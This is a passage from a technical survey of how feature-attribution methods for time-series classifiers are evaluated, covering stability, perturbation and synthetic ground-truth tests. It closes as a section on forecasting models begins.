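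Max-sensitivity needs a radius, and no single radius suits channels with different units, such as the temperature and blood pressure in a patient record. Evaluators often standardise each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a radius of 0.1 means a tenth of that channel's original standard deviation. Standardising doesn't help with a channel that records whether a ventilator is on or off, because any small change still produces a value that can't occur.

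The length of the series also matters, because when software moves each value independently by up to 0.02, the typical Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed series grows with the square root of the number of values. One benchmark described below includes series of 24 points and of 4,201 points, and the longer series typically move about 13 times as far.

Max-sensitivity also handles short delays badly. Even in a smooth series, a delay of one step can change some values by 0.09, more than four times Captum's default radius of 0.02, so max-sensitivity with that radius never tests what happens when a recording starts a moment later. A larger radius would include the delay, but would penalise an attribution that correctly moves with the signal. If a spike arrives one step early and the attribution changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0), the distance between the two attributions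 is √2, the same as if the second had highlighted an unrelated point.

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) handles delays with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to align two series before measuring the distance between them. It gives the two attributions above a distance of 0. However, the paper uses it to compare attributions for different series of the same class, not to compute max-sensitivity. Warping can also hide a real mistake, because an attribution with the right shape at the wrong time gets a distance of 0 too.

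Stability also depends on how the series is represented. *Explanation Space* (2024) compares attributions to raw values, to the frequencies that make up the series, and to the differences between successive values. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise, the instability of Integrated Gradients was 0.00132 for raw values, 0.00010 for frequencies and 0.00261 for differences.

### Twelve methods on six datasets

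In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) scored 12 attribution methods on five datasets from the UCR/UEA archive and an artificial dataset of single-point anomalies. They adapted AlexNet, an early image network, to standardised series and used 100 test series per dataset. For infidelity, they drew 100 perturbations. Max-sensitivity takes much longer because it requires recomputing the attribution for every altered input, and they seem to have measured it on only one series per dataset.

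They also ran a form of insertion test. Starting from a series of zeros, they restored the points in order of attribution until the network's predictions matched its original ones for 90% of the series. The table shows their results for ten of the methods, averaged over the six datasets. Roughness is the average absolute difference between the attributions of neighbouring time points, so a smooth attribution has a low value.

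| Method | Max-sensitivity | Points needed to restore 90% of predictions | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0 | 48% | 0.014 |
| Occlusion | 0.04 | 20% | 0.040 |
| Feature ablation | 0.04 | 20% | 0.063 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 28% | 0.064 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.12 | 13% | 0.082 |
| Saliency | 0.15 | 37% | 0.110 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.50 | 28% | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.73 | 28% | 0.066 |
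| KernelSHAP | 0.85 | 33% | 0.143 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.93 | 29% | 0.065 |

Dynamask has a perfect max-sensitivity and the worst result on restoring predictions. It learns a mask and pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1, so a tiny change in the input doesn't alter them. But the mask hardly ranks the points within each of those two groups. On FaceDetection, a dataset with 144 channels, Dynamask needed every point to restore 90% of the predictions, while Guided Backpropagation needed only 2% of the points.

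GradientSHAP, a randomised relative of Integrated Gradients, is about as smooth as Integrated Gradients and restores predictions about as quickly, but its max-sensitivity is nine times as high. This is probably because GradientSHAP draws random samples, as LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling do. Running such a method twice on the same series gives two different attributions, and max-sensitivity includes this difference as if altering the input had caused it. An evaluator could check for this by recomputing the attribution on the unaltered series, or avoid it by using the same random draws for every input.

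Guided Backpropagation did best at restoring predictions, but the doubts raised by image experiments apply here too. When Mercier and colleagues randomised the upper layers of the network, Guided Backpropagation's attributions changed little, and much less than those of the other methods. Löffler and colleagues also found that its attributions often stayed similar after randomisation.

The infidelity scores varied much less. The gap between the best and worst method ranged from 3% on FordA to 16% on CharacterTrajectories, a dataset of handwriting movements. Mercier and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods have a slight advantage, but some of the differences seem due to chance. Feature ablation and a variant called feature permutation had identical results, to the last printed digit, for restored predictions, max-sensitivity and roughness on all six datasets. They almost certainly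 produced the same attributions, but their infidelity scores on the heartbeat dataset ECG5000 were 0.846 and 0.795. All 12 methods scored between 0.790 and 0.846 on that dataset, so the random perturbations alone could account for nine-tenths of the range. On four other datasets, the scores of these two methods differed by 8% to 27% of the range.

### TimeREISE on 17 datasets

Three of the same researchers later developed TimeREISE, which extends RISE by combining masks that vary in segment length and in the proportion of points they hide. In *TimeREISE*, they compared it with five other methods on 17 datasets, using InceptionTime, a convolutional network designed for time series. They scored 100 test series from each dataset and measured deletion and insertion by accuracy, starting insertion from a series of mean values. They used 1,000 perturbations per series for infidelity and 10 for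 max-sensitivity, but did not report the noise distribution or the radius.

| Average over 17 datasets | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Infidelity (lower) | Max-sensitivity (lower) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeREISE | 0.2516 | 0.7510 | 4.6859 | 0.0533 | 0.0267 |
| Occlusion | 0.3342 | 0.6653 | 4.6933 | 0.0635 | 0.0565 |
| Feature ablation | 0.3295 | 0.6514 | 4.6867 | 0.0638 | 0.0838 |
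| Guided Backpropagation | 0.3220 | 0.6556 | 4.6901 | 0.1172 | 0.0977 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3348 | 0.5989 | 4.6952 | 0.1448 | 0.1087 |
| LIME | 0.3393 | 0.6117 | 4.6842 | 0.2182 | 0.1263 |

TimeREISE leads on deletion, insertion and max-sensitivity, and its lead is spread over many datasets. It had the best deletion score on 13 datasets and the best insertion score on 14. The researchers write that it was best on insertion only twice, but their table shows 14. It had the best max-sensitivity on 10 datasets, and Occlusion had the best on 6. Deletion and insertion suit TimeREISE, though, because it works by hiding parts of the input, as RISE does.

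The result on FaceDetection is suspiciously good. TimeREISE scored 0.008 on deletion and 0.997 on insertion, although InceptionTime classified only 68% of the intact series correctly. Unless the researchers measured agreement with the network's own predictions, the network must have been far more accurate on partly erased series than on intact ones. This could happen if the attribution ranked values that favor the true class first and those that count against it last, since insertion restores values in that order. The score would then describe how the network behaves on strange inputs rather than why it classified the intact series as it did.

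Accuracy also has a floor that depends on the dataset. Once a network assigns every emptied series to one class, its accuracy equals the share of series in that class. All six deletion scores lie between 0.76 and 0.78 on the two-class artificial anomaly dataset, and below 0.09 on the 42-class NonInvasiveFetalECG. Averaging scores over datasets therefore mixes very different scales.

### Why infidelity barely changed

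The six average infidelity scores lie between 4.684 and 4.695, a range the researchers call insignificant. Two datasets, NonInvasiveFetalECG (about 51.7) and ElectricDevices (about 18.1), account for 88% of the average. The researchers name PhalangesOutlinesCorrect instead of NonInvasiveFetalECG, but the infidelity for PhalangesOutlinesCorrect was only about 0.44. LIME has the best average and Integrated Gradients the worst, and 95% of the gap between them comes from MelbournePedestrian, whose series have 24 points.

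Judging from the numbers, a possible explanation is that the attributions predicted tiny changes compared with the actual ones, but the published results can't confirm this. Suppose the output changes by 7.2 and three attributions predict changes of 0.01, 0 and −0.02. The squared errors are 51.7, 51.8 and 52.1, all close to 7.2², which is the score of an attribution that is zero everywhere. If this happened, infidelity would measure how strongly the network responds to noise and would hardly depend on the attribution.

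The predicted changes could have been small because the attributions were on the wrong scale. TimeREISE, for example, rescales its attributions to run from 0 to 1, whatever the units of the network's output. The predictions may instead have had almost no correlation with the actual changes, in which case Captum's rescaling option would shrink the predictions towards zero to minimise the error.

The results of the two studies fit this explanation. On FordA, infidelity was about 1.4 with AlexNet and 0.012 with InceptionTime, a difference of more than a hundredfold. Changing the attribution method changed either figure by less than 4%. The studies used different networks and may also have used different noise, but neither the network nor the noise is a property of the attributions.

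Evaluators could detect the problem by also reporting the infidelity of an all-zero attribution. If a real attribution's infidelity is no lower, the attribution has failed to predict the changes in the output.

### Single points or segments

Löffler and colleagues scored nine attribution methods on six datasets with two kinds of convolutional network. They used five measures for classification:

- faithfulness, a form of deletion test
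- robustness, which is max-sensitivity with the sign reversed
- sanity, which checks whether an attribution changes when the network's weights are randomised
- inter-class sensitivity, which is high when the attributions for the most and least likely classes differ
- intra-class stability, which compares attributions within a class by dynamic time warping

Löffler and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Temporal Importance takes the individual values with the highest attributions, up to 20% of the series, and replaces them with average values. Temporal Sub-sequences replaces a segment around the highest attribution. Grad-CAM and a combination of Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation did best on Temporal Importance but comparatively badly on Temporal Sub-sequences. Löffler and colleagues suspect that the important points in many datasets don't form a single cluster, so replacing one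 segment misses most of them.

The results also depended on how the network was trained. Mild dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave better Temporal Importance scores than penalties on large weights. The penalties tended to improve Temporal Sub-sequences. These differences appeared even when the networks were about equally accurate, so changing a training setting can look like a change in attribution quality.

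Random attributions scored 0.57 on Temporal Importance for one network on FordB. Löffler and colleagues consider this score relatively high and take it as a warning that even the methods with good scores need further tests.

Löffler and colleagues' robustness results partly contradict other studies. SmoothGrad was among the less stable methods, although Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing usually lowers max-sensitivity. Random sampling may again be responsible, because SmoothGrad averaged only 60 noisy copies of each series. KernelSHAP was relatively stable here but among the least stable in *Time to Focus*. Löffler and colleagues grouped the time points into 50 features and used 1,000 samples, which probably made KernelSHAP's estimates less noisy. They also did not divide the sensitivity score by the size of the attribution, so a method could look stable only because its attribution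 values were small.

Max-sensitivity was also slow to compute, and hit a 12-day time limit for one network on ElectricDevices. The measures correlated weakly with one another, which Löffler and colleagues interpret as evidence that each captures a different property. They may be right, but correlations would also be low if some of the measures were mostly noise.

### Counting changed predictions

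Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tested seven attribution methods with 16 ways of replacing values. They replaced more and more of the top-ranked points, from 1% to 75% of the series, and counted how many training series changed class.

The best attribution method depended on the replacement. On FordA, which has 3,601 training series, Occlusion changed the most predictions (2,029) when Schlegel and Keim replaced single points with zero, while saliency changed the most (2,088) when they replaced segments with an extremely low value. They recommend combining several replacements.

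Many of the FordA counts contain almost no information about the attributions. For the nine single-point replacements and the six methods other than Occlusion, all 54 counts lie between 1,743 and 1,746. This is probably because the network assigns almost any heavily altered series to the same class, so the count is the number of series that started in the other class. In a later study, Schlegel and Keim reported that predictions on FordA changed in only one direction.

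The segment replacements may favor scattered attributions. Each selected point alters a segment covering 10% of the series, or 50 points on FordA and FordB. Selecting five adjacent points alters about 54 values, while selecting five scattered points can alter 250. When Schlegel and Keim set segments to zero on FordB, KernelSHAP's selections changed 3,472 of 3,636 predictions, compared with 3,425 for saliency and only 1,557 for Occlusion. In *Time to Focus*, KernelSHAP and saliency had the roughest attributions, and Occlusion was one of the smoothest methods. KernelSHAP may therefore have done well here largely because selecting scattered points replaces more values. Schlegel and Keim call it the best method when time allows, but Wei and colleagues found that it came last on all their datasets.

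The later study, *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (2023), proposes a score that uses more than the number of changed predictions:

ASI = ¼ · [w1·same + w2·(1 − JS) + w3·ρ(a, a′) + w4·(1 − ρ(x, x′))].

x and a are the original series and its attribution, and x′ and a′ are the series and attribution after changing the top-ranked points. "Same" is 1 if the predicted class stays the same and 0 otherwise. JS is a distance between the old and new class probabilities, and ρ is a correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better, and the best scores come from a small change to the series that produces a large change in the prediction and the attribution.

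Despite its name, the indicator gives better scores to attributions that change. This doesn't contradict max-sensitivity, because a series that now belongs to another class should get a different attribution. A method that returns the same heatmap for every input therefore does badly on the third term, even though its max-sensitivity would be perfect.

The indicator depends heavily on its weights. Schlegel and Keim used 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 3, which puts 60% of the weight on keeping the altered series similar to the original. A method can do well on that term by choosing points whose values are already close to the replacement, whether or not the network uses them. On FordA, Schlegel and Keim found that Integrated Gradients was one of the two most suitable methods when judged by infidelity, but less suitable when judged by the indicator.

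### Combining replacements and classifiers

If the best attribution method depends on the replacement, an evaluator can try many replacements and combine the results. Šimić, Veas and Sabol did this with 23 replacements, 12 attribution methods, five network designs and five datasets in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (2025). In early experiments, they saw the predicted probability fall from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the altered points mattered.

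Like Samek and colleagues' ABPC, their score compares the curves for removing the least and the most relevant values first. If Lk and Mk are the outputs at point k of these two curves, the Decaying Degradation Score is

DDS = Σ (Lk − Mk) · ((n − k + 1)/n)³, summing over k = 1, …, n,

divided by its largest possible value. The cubic weights make early differences count most. As with ABPC, a replacement that ruins every series gives a score close to 0.

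In the four-point example, where points 2 and 3 are redundant, removing points in the order 2, 3, 1, 4 gives an unweighted average gap of 0.30. The normalised DDS is only 0.15, counting the intact series as the first point of each curve. Removing point 2 alone changes nothing, while removing point 4 lowers the output by 0.1, so the first gap, which gets the most weight, is negative. Redundancy is common in time series, so it can make a good ranking look worse on the DDS. The order 2, 1, 4, 3 has a DDS of 0.

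The Perturbation Effect Size, or PES, measures consistency. It is the share of series with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. The Consistency-Magnitude-Index combines the two:

CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|),

or 0 if the average DDS and the PES have opposite signs. For example, a method with an average DDS of 0.2 that ranks 80 of 100 series correctly and 20 backwards has a PES of 0.6 and a CMI of 0.3.

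Because the formula uses absolute values, a method that always ranks the points backwards gets the same CMI as one that ranks them correctly. Šimić and colleagues argue that users can reverse such a ranking, but to do so they need the sign of the DDS as well as the CMI.

They average each method's ranks across replacements, weighting each replacement by the square of the best CMI any method achieved with it. In their example, the best CMI was 0.049 with uniform noise and 0.451 with the series mean, so the mean counts about 84 times as much as the noise. Feature ablation ranked first with noise, third with the mean, and third overall.

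This reduces the influence of replacements that ruin every series. But a replacement can also produce a high CMI because it matches the way one attribution method removes features, and it would then get extra weight for favoring that method.

Šimić and colleagues found no replacement or attribution method that was best for every network and dataset. The choice of replacement affected the results more than the size of the altered regions, which they suggest setting to 2% to 5% of the series. They also found that how well a replacement works depends on what the model has learned, so an evaluator can't choose one from the data alone.

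AMEE, a framework by Nguyen, Nguyen and Ifrim, averages over classifiers as well as perturbations, so its results are less likely to depend on one network's unusual response to altered series. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes frameworks of this kind as recommending the explanation method whose selected points cause the greatest total loss of accuracy.

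However, averaging over classifiers has the same drawback as ROAR, because the result may not describe any particular model. If one heartbeat classifier relies on a recording artefact that the others do not use, an attribution that correctly highlights the artefact will get a poor average score.

### Smooth attributions and faithfulness

Averaged over 17 datasets, TimeREISE comes first on deletion, insertion and max-sensitivity, and Integrated Gradients and LIME take the last two places on all three. Ranking all six methods by roughness gives exactly the same order as ranking them by max-sensitivity, so the methods with smoother attributions are also the more stable ones.

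Results on individual datasets show that smooth attributions aren't necessarily faithful. TimeREISE produced the smoothest attributions on all 17 datasets, but had the worst deletion score of the six methods on HandOutlines and NonInvasiveFetalECG. On AsphaltRegularity, its max-sensitivity was about a tenth of the next best, but its insertion score was the lowest, although all six were above 0.98. The four datasets where it didn't have the best deletion score were all among the five with the longest series, possibly because random masks estimate the importance of individual points less precisely when there are more of them.

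The *TimeREISE* preprint said that noisy, spiky attributions were better suited to insertion, but the journal version explains the method's good insertion scores by its smoothness.

Evidence about Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps, is also mixed. It did well on both robustness and Temporal Importance in the study by Löffler and colleagues, but poorly on faithfulness in *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of 90 electrocardiogram networks. When the researchers altered the 30% of the input that SmoothGrad ranked highest, AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing, fell to about 0.50. It was still 0.92 after they altered the parts that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

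The electrocardiogram result may exaggerate the difference, because scattered changes can disrupt a network's predictions even when they miss the important points. Still, that result and Dynamask's poor results are good reasons not to assume that a stable attribution is faithful. Smoothing usually improves max-sensitivity, but its effect on faithfulness varies with the dataset and the test.

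## Tests on series with known answers, and scores that depend on the class

When two scores disagree about an attribution on a real series, there is no known correct attribution to compare it with. Researchers therefore also make artificial series, placing the evidence for each class at known positions. They have used these to investigate a problem first noticed on real series, where a perturbation score can be high for one class and close to zero for another.

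### Planting a pattern

Experimenters usually build each series as x = n + f, where n is a background signal, such as random noise, and f is zero except in a short window, where it contains a pattern that depends on the class. One class might have a single pulse and the other a brief oscillation. The software records the window as a mask, with 1 inside and 0 outside. Experimenters usually place the window at random so that the network can't learn the class from the position alone.

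A good attribution should give its highest values to points in the window. Suppose a series has eight points, the pattern is at points 3 and 4, and the attribution is (0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.3, 0). The evaluator selects the top-ranked points and computes precision, the share of selected points that are in the window, and recall, the share of the window's points that are selected.

| Points selected | Precision | Recall |
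|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3, 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 7, 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

Plotting precision against recall and measuring the area underneath gives the AUC-PR, which is about 0.79 here. A random ranking would score about 0.25, the share of the series that the window occupies. To compare windows of different lengths, evaluators can rescale the area:

AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − share) / (1 − share).

This gives a score of 0.72 in the example, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The comparison doesn't alter the series, so it needs no replacement value and creates no off-distribution inputs.

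### An early benchmark with 50 channels

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 synthetic datasets by combining ten layouts with seven kinds of background. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to a chosen block of values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block could be large or small, stay in place or move, and cover many channels briefly or a few channels for a long time. They tested ten attribution methods on four network designs: two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They reported results for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

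They weighted precision and recall by the attribution values. In the eight-point example, points 3 and 7 have a weighted precision of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, because 0.4 of their combined 0.7 is in the window. Their weighted recall is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. This version of recall is flawed because an informative point with an attribution of zero adds nothing to the denominator. A method that gives point 4 an attribution of zero would have perfect recall after selecting point 3.

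Most methods found the right time steps but not the right channels. If one channel had a high attribution at a time step, nearly all the others did too. The network design affected the results more than the attribution method did. When Ismail and colleagues gave a whole series to an image network as a picture, or joined its channels into one long series for the TCN, the maps became much clearer. They suspect that the methods confuse the time and channel dimensions, but they have not identified the mathematical cause.

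Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two dimensions:

1. Set all channels to zero at one time step, recompute the attribution and add up how much it changed. This is the time score.
2. At each time step with a high enough time score, do the same for one channel at a time. This is the channel score.
3. Multiply the two scores.

For example, a time score of 4 with channel scores of 2 and 0.1 gives final values of 8 and 0.4, so the important channel now stands out. The drawback is the extra computation. If the second step covers the top tenth of the time steps, a 50-by-50 series needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 attributions instead of one. A version that scores times and channels independently needs 100.

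The table shows results for the TCN on two of the layouts. The accuracy area comes from a deletion test that redraws masked values from the background distribution.

| Method | Middle box: AUC-PR (higher is better) | Middle box: accuracy area (lower) | Moving box: AUC-PR | Moving box: accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.9 | 0.225 | 95.4 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 94.1 |
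| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.0 | 0.241 | 92.9 |
| Rescaled gradient | 0.399 | 62.2 | 0.335 | 84.0 |

Rescaling helped on both layouts, but the results were still poor. In the standard versions of these layouts, more than 35% of the values are informative, so a random selection would have a precision of at least 0.35. If the table uses those versions, the three ordinary methods were no better than chance.

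The deletion test also ranked the three ordinary methods backwards on the middle box. SmoothGrad had the best accuracy area but matched the planted block worst, while DeepSHAP had the worst area and the best match. Ismail and colleagues found this in many of their experiments, and concluded that a steep fall in accuracy doesn't show that an attribution marks the right features.

### Perturbation scores that work for one class

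Most benchmarks report one average over all classes, which can hide differences between them. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, by Gregor Baer and three co-authors, examined these differences on four UCR datasets. FordA, FordB and Wafer (sensor recordings from chip manufacturing) have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset and scored five attribution methods on up to 300 test series per class.

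They used the degradation score, which, like ABPC, is the average gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. A score of 0 means the order made no difference. They removed up to half of each series and tried six replacements for the removed values: zero, a local average, two kinds of random noise, a sign flip and inversion around the maximum. They also tried constants from −2 to 2.

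To account for differences between classes, they subtract a penalty from the average score:

adjusted score = average − ½·|class 1 average − class 0 average|.

If both classes have the same number of series, this is the score of the class that scored worse. We can therefore work out each class's score from the published averages and adjusted scores. The table shows this for occlusion with zeros as the replacement.

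| Dataset and network | Average | Better class | Worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | 0.130 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | 0.205 | 0.411 | −0.001 |
| FordB, ResNet | 0.058 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | 0.103 | 0.191 | 0.015 |
| Wafer, ResNet | 0.138 | 0.263 | 0.013 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | 0.278 | 0.540 | 0.016 |

In every row, nearly all of the average comes from one class. On FordA with InceptionTime, the worse class scored between −0.001 and 0.002 whichever of the six replacements was used. Replacements with high averages tended to have the largest gaps between classes. The gaps were smaller on ElectricDevices, although averaging over all pairs of its seven classes may hide a few large gaps.

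The average can therefore depend on how common each class is. About 89% of the Wafer test series belong to one class. With the same network and attributions, the average over the full test set would be about 0.48 if the better class in the last row were the common one, and about 0.07 if it were the rare one.

### When the replacement value looks like a class

The researchers' explanation is that a network can learn to associate the replacement value with one class. For example, a network that separates flat series from series with a spike might give "spike" a probability of 0.9 if any value is above 1, and 0.1 otherwise. An evaluator tests two series by replacing two of the four points in each with zero.

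For (0, 0, 3, 0), a correct attribution ranks point 3 first. Removing that point immediately lowers the probability of "spike" from 0.9 to 0.1, while removing the least relevant points changes nothing, so the degradation score is 0.8. For the flat series (0, 0, 0, 0), replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing in either order, so every attribution scores 0. The average over both series is 0.4, and the adjusted score is 0.

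A different constant doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the replacement is 3, altering any point of the flat series creates a spike, and the spiked series keeps its spike whatever order its points are altered in, so both series score 0.

Real data gave some support for this explanation. On FordB with InceptionTime, one class's scores stayed near zero with all six replacements, while the other's varied widely. On FordA and FordB, the class with worse scores usually did best with a constant of about 0.5, and many negative constants gave it a negative score. Schlegel and Keim found that altered FordA series changed class in only one direction, which fits the same explanation.

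The penalty shows that scores differ between classes, but not why. The test may be unable to grade attributions for one class, or the attributions for that class may really be worse. Finding out which is true requires series with known answers.

### Synthetic series with unequal classes

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted patterns in 150-point series of random noise. They made eight datasets, two for each of four patterns: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a rising trend. Both classes in a dataset had the same pattern, differing only in its amplitude or length. In the amplitude datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the length datasets, it lasted 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

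They trained the same two network designs on 1,000 series per dataset and scored gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion on 300 test series. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on the amplitude-pulse dataset, where it was 72%. For each attribution, they computed AUC-PR′ and the degradation score, with zeros or fresh noise as the replacement. They replaced as many points as the planted pattern contained.

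Averaged over networks and methods, AUC-PR′ was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, which makes sense because a stronger or longer pattern is easier to find. The degradation score was higher for class 0 in six of the eight. Going by the published averages, the two measures were higher for opposite classes in five datasets. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

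The table shows the dataset with sine waves of different amplitude, using zeros as the replacement.

| Network and method | AUC-PR′, class 0 | AUC-PR′, class 1 | Degradation, class 0 | Degradation, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, gradient | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.043 |
| ResNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| ResNet, occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
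| InceptionTime, gradient | 0.139 | 0.573 | 0.371 | 0.453 |
| InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | 0.645 | 0.537 | 0.415 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |

With ResNet, the degradation scores are much better for class 0, although the attributions match the planted pattern better in class 1. With InceptionTime, the two classes score much closer together. The other datasets are similar. In the six datasets without level shifts, ResNet's average degradation score was always better for class 0, while InceptionTime's was better for class 1 in four. Of InceptionTime's two exceptions, one was the network with 72% accuracy and the other was nearly a tie. The contradiction therefore came mainly from ResNet, and averaging over both network designs obscures this.

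Baer and colleagues conclude that part of the class difference is real, because it also appears when they compare attributions with known answers. A difference in the strength or length of a pattern is enough to produce it. They also conclude that a model's sensitivity to altered points is a poor guide to where the class-defining pattern is. The experiment doesn't directly test the earlier explanation that the replacement value resembles one class, although that explanation would predict a strong dependence on the network.

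### Whether the planted pattern is the right answer

A mask marks where the experimenter put the evidence, so a faithful attribution will not match it if the network used something else. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* objects that if each input has one fixed answer, an explanation keeps the same score even when the model is replaced with a completely different one. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the importance scores built into the data do not match the trained model's decision boundary.

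Experimenters usually argue that an accurate network must have used the planted pattern, because nothing else in the data identifies the class. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, warns that this argument fails if the generating process leaves an accidental clue, such as a difference in overall variability between the classes.

The amplitude datasets may contain such a clue. A sine wave of amplitude 2 over 60 of 150 points raises the variance of a series from 1 to about 1.8, while a wave of amplitude 1 raises it to only 1.2. If each series is standardised separately, the background noise has a standard deviation of about 0.75 in class 1 and 0.91 in class 0. By a rough calculation, a classifier could identify the class from the 90 background points alone about nine times in ten.

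Both networks classified at least 99.7% of this dataset correctly, so they probably used the wave too. But if ResNet also used the background, an attribution that highlighted it would be faithful, and AUC-PR′ would count that as an error. Setting points to zero also makes a series quieter and so more like class 1, which could explain why ResNet's degradation scores for class 1 were so low. It doesn't explain why replacing points with noise had a similar effect.

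A network can also use only part of a pattern. If it recognises a level shift from its two edges, an attribution that highlights only those edges is correct. For a shift that lasts 60 points, that attribution has perfect precision but a recall of 3%. Baer and colleagues suspect this is why the level-shift datasets had low scores on both measures. They also note that their single patterns in one channel are much simpler than most real series.

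*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* avoids the mismatch by taking the known answer from the classifier. It starts from the artificial birds in FunnyBirds, reduces each to a silhouette and records the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. This produces a series of up to 1,251 points in which a wing or a beak is a segment. To measure the wing's importance, the software removes it from the picture, traces the outline again and records the change in the classifier's output. The test is valid even though the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63, because the known answer describes what the classifier does, whether or not its predictions are correct.

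However, the method has its own bias, because removing one part at a time is a form of occlusion and so assigns no importance to redundant parts. Removing a wing also changes the length of the outline, which can shift every later point in the series.

### What xaitimesynth standardises

Most research groups have written their own generators for series with known answers, which makes results hard to compare. Baer's Python package provides a shared one. Users choose a background, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, and add a pattern, such as a peak, a trough or a pulse. They also set the pattern's length, position and channels. The package records the masks automatically, and users can share the whole design as a short text file.

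It also includes eight ways of comparing an attribution with a mask, and they can give quite different impressions. For the eight-point attribution (0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.3, 0), with the pattern at points 3 and 4:

- Relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution inside the window, is 0.6.
- Relevance rank accuracy, the share of the top two points inside the window, is 0.5.
- The pointing game, which checks only the highest-ranked point, gives a perfect 1.

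Existing software covered parts of this work. Time Interpret, for example, offers perturbation scores and comparisons with masks, but it doesn't generate series. A shared generator makes experiments easier to repeat, though a particular design may still contain accidental clues.

### AnchorMoE and its distractors

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) used known-answer data to test *AnchorMoE*, a classifier that produces its own attributions. It divides a series into short patches and computes a contribution from each one, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Xie and colleagues compared these contributions with eight other attribution methods and a random ranking.

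The synthetic series have 128 points, four channels and three classes, with one or two class-defining patterns of 16 points each. Two of the four datasets also contain distractors, conspicuous patterns unrelated to the class. The other two contain a weak shift in the last channel that depends on the class but isn't marked in the mask. The table gives the AUC-PR for selected methods. FIT is a time-series method that alters the input.

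| Dataset | Random | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | FIT | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern, unmarked shift | 0.199 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.353 | 0.584 |
| Two patterns, unmarked shift | 0.389 | 0.317 | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.643 |
| Two patterns, one distractor | 0.392 | 0.512 | 0.734 | 0.578 | 0.799 |
| Two patterns, three distractors | 0.396 | 0.492 | 0.657 | 0.589 | 0.746 |

AnchorMoE did best on all four datasets. The datasets with distractors are better evidence, because a distractor doesn't help a network predict the class. The shift does help, so a network may well use it, but it isn't marked as part of the known answer, so an attribution that correctly shows the network using it gets a lower score. Gradients did worse than random only on the two datasets with the shift. Two of the eight other methods, DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input, have identical results throughout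 and presumably produced the same attributions, so AnchorMoE was effectively compared with seven methods.

Xie and colleagues used two other tests on seven real datasets. For the first, they kept the top-ranked 20% of time steps, masked the rest and retrained a separate classifier on the result. Like ROAR, this test doesn't examine the original model. Keeping a random 20% gave 77% accuracy on CharacterTrajectories and 71% on Cricket, where the steps ranked highest by gradients and Integrated Gradients gave only 68%. Random steps spread over a whole recording can preserve its general shape, which a few clusters of steps may not do.

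The second test measured the difference in accuracy between removing the most relevant points first and removing the least relevant points first. Removed points were replaced with averages from the training data. Random rankings scored close to zero, as they should. AnchorMoE came first on all seven datasets in this test, but on only three outright in the retraining test. On recordings of heart sounds, FIT beat AnchorMoE 0.777 to 0.729 in the retraining test but lost 0.347 to 0.431 in the second test.

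AnchorMoE's contributions add up exactly to the class score, but they don't necessarily predict what happens when a patch is removed. The network compares each patch with the average of all patches and rescales the weights to sum to 1, so removing one patch changes the contributions of the others.

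## Scoring attributions for forecasting models

Removing evidence for a class should lower the class probability, but removing an input that a forecast depends on may raise or lower the forecast. For example, a sales forecast may fall when a promotion is removed from the input and rise when last week's slump is removed. Most forecasting models also predict several future steps, called horizons, and an input that matters for tomorrow's forecast may be irrelevant to next month's.

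### Measuring how far a forecast moves

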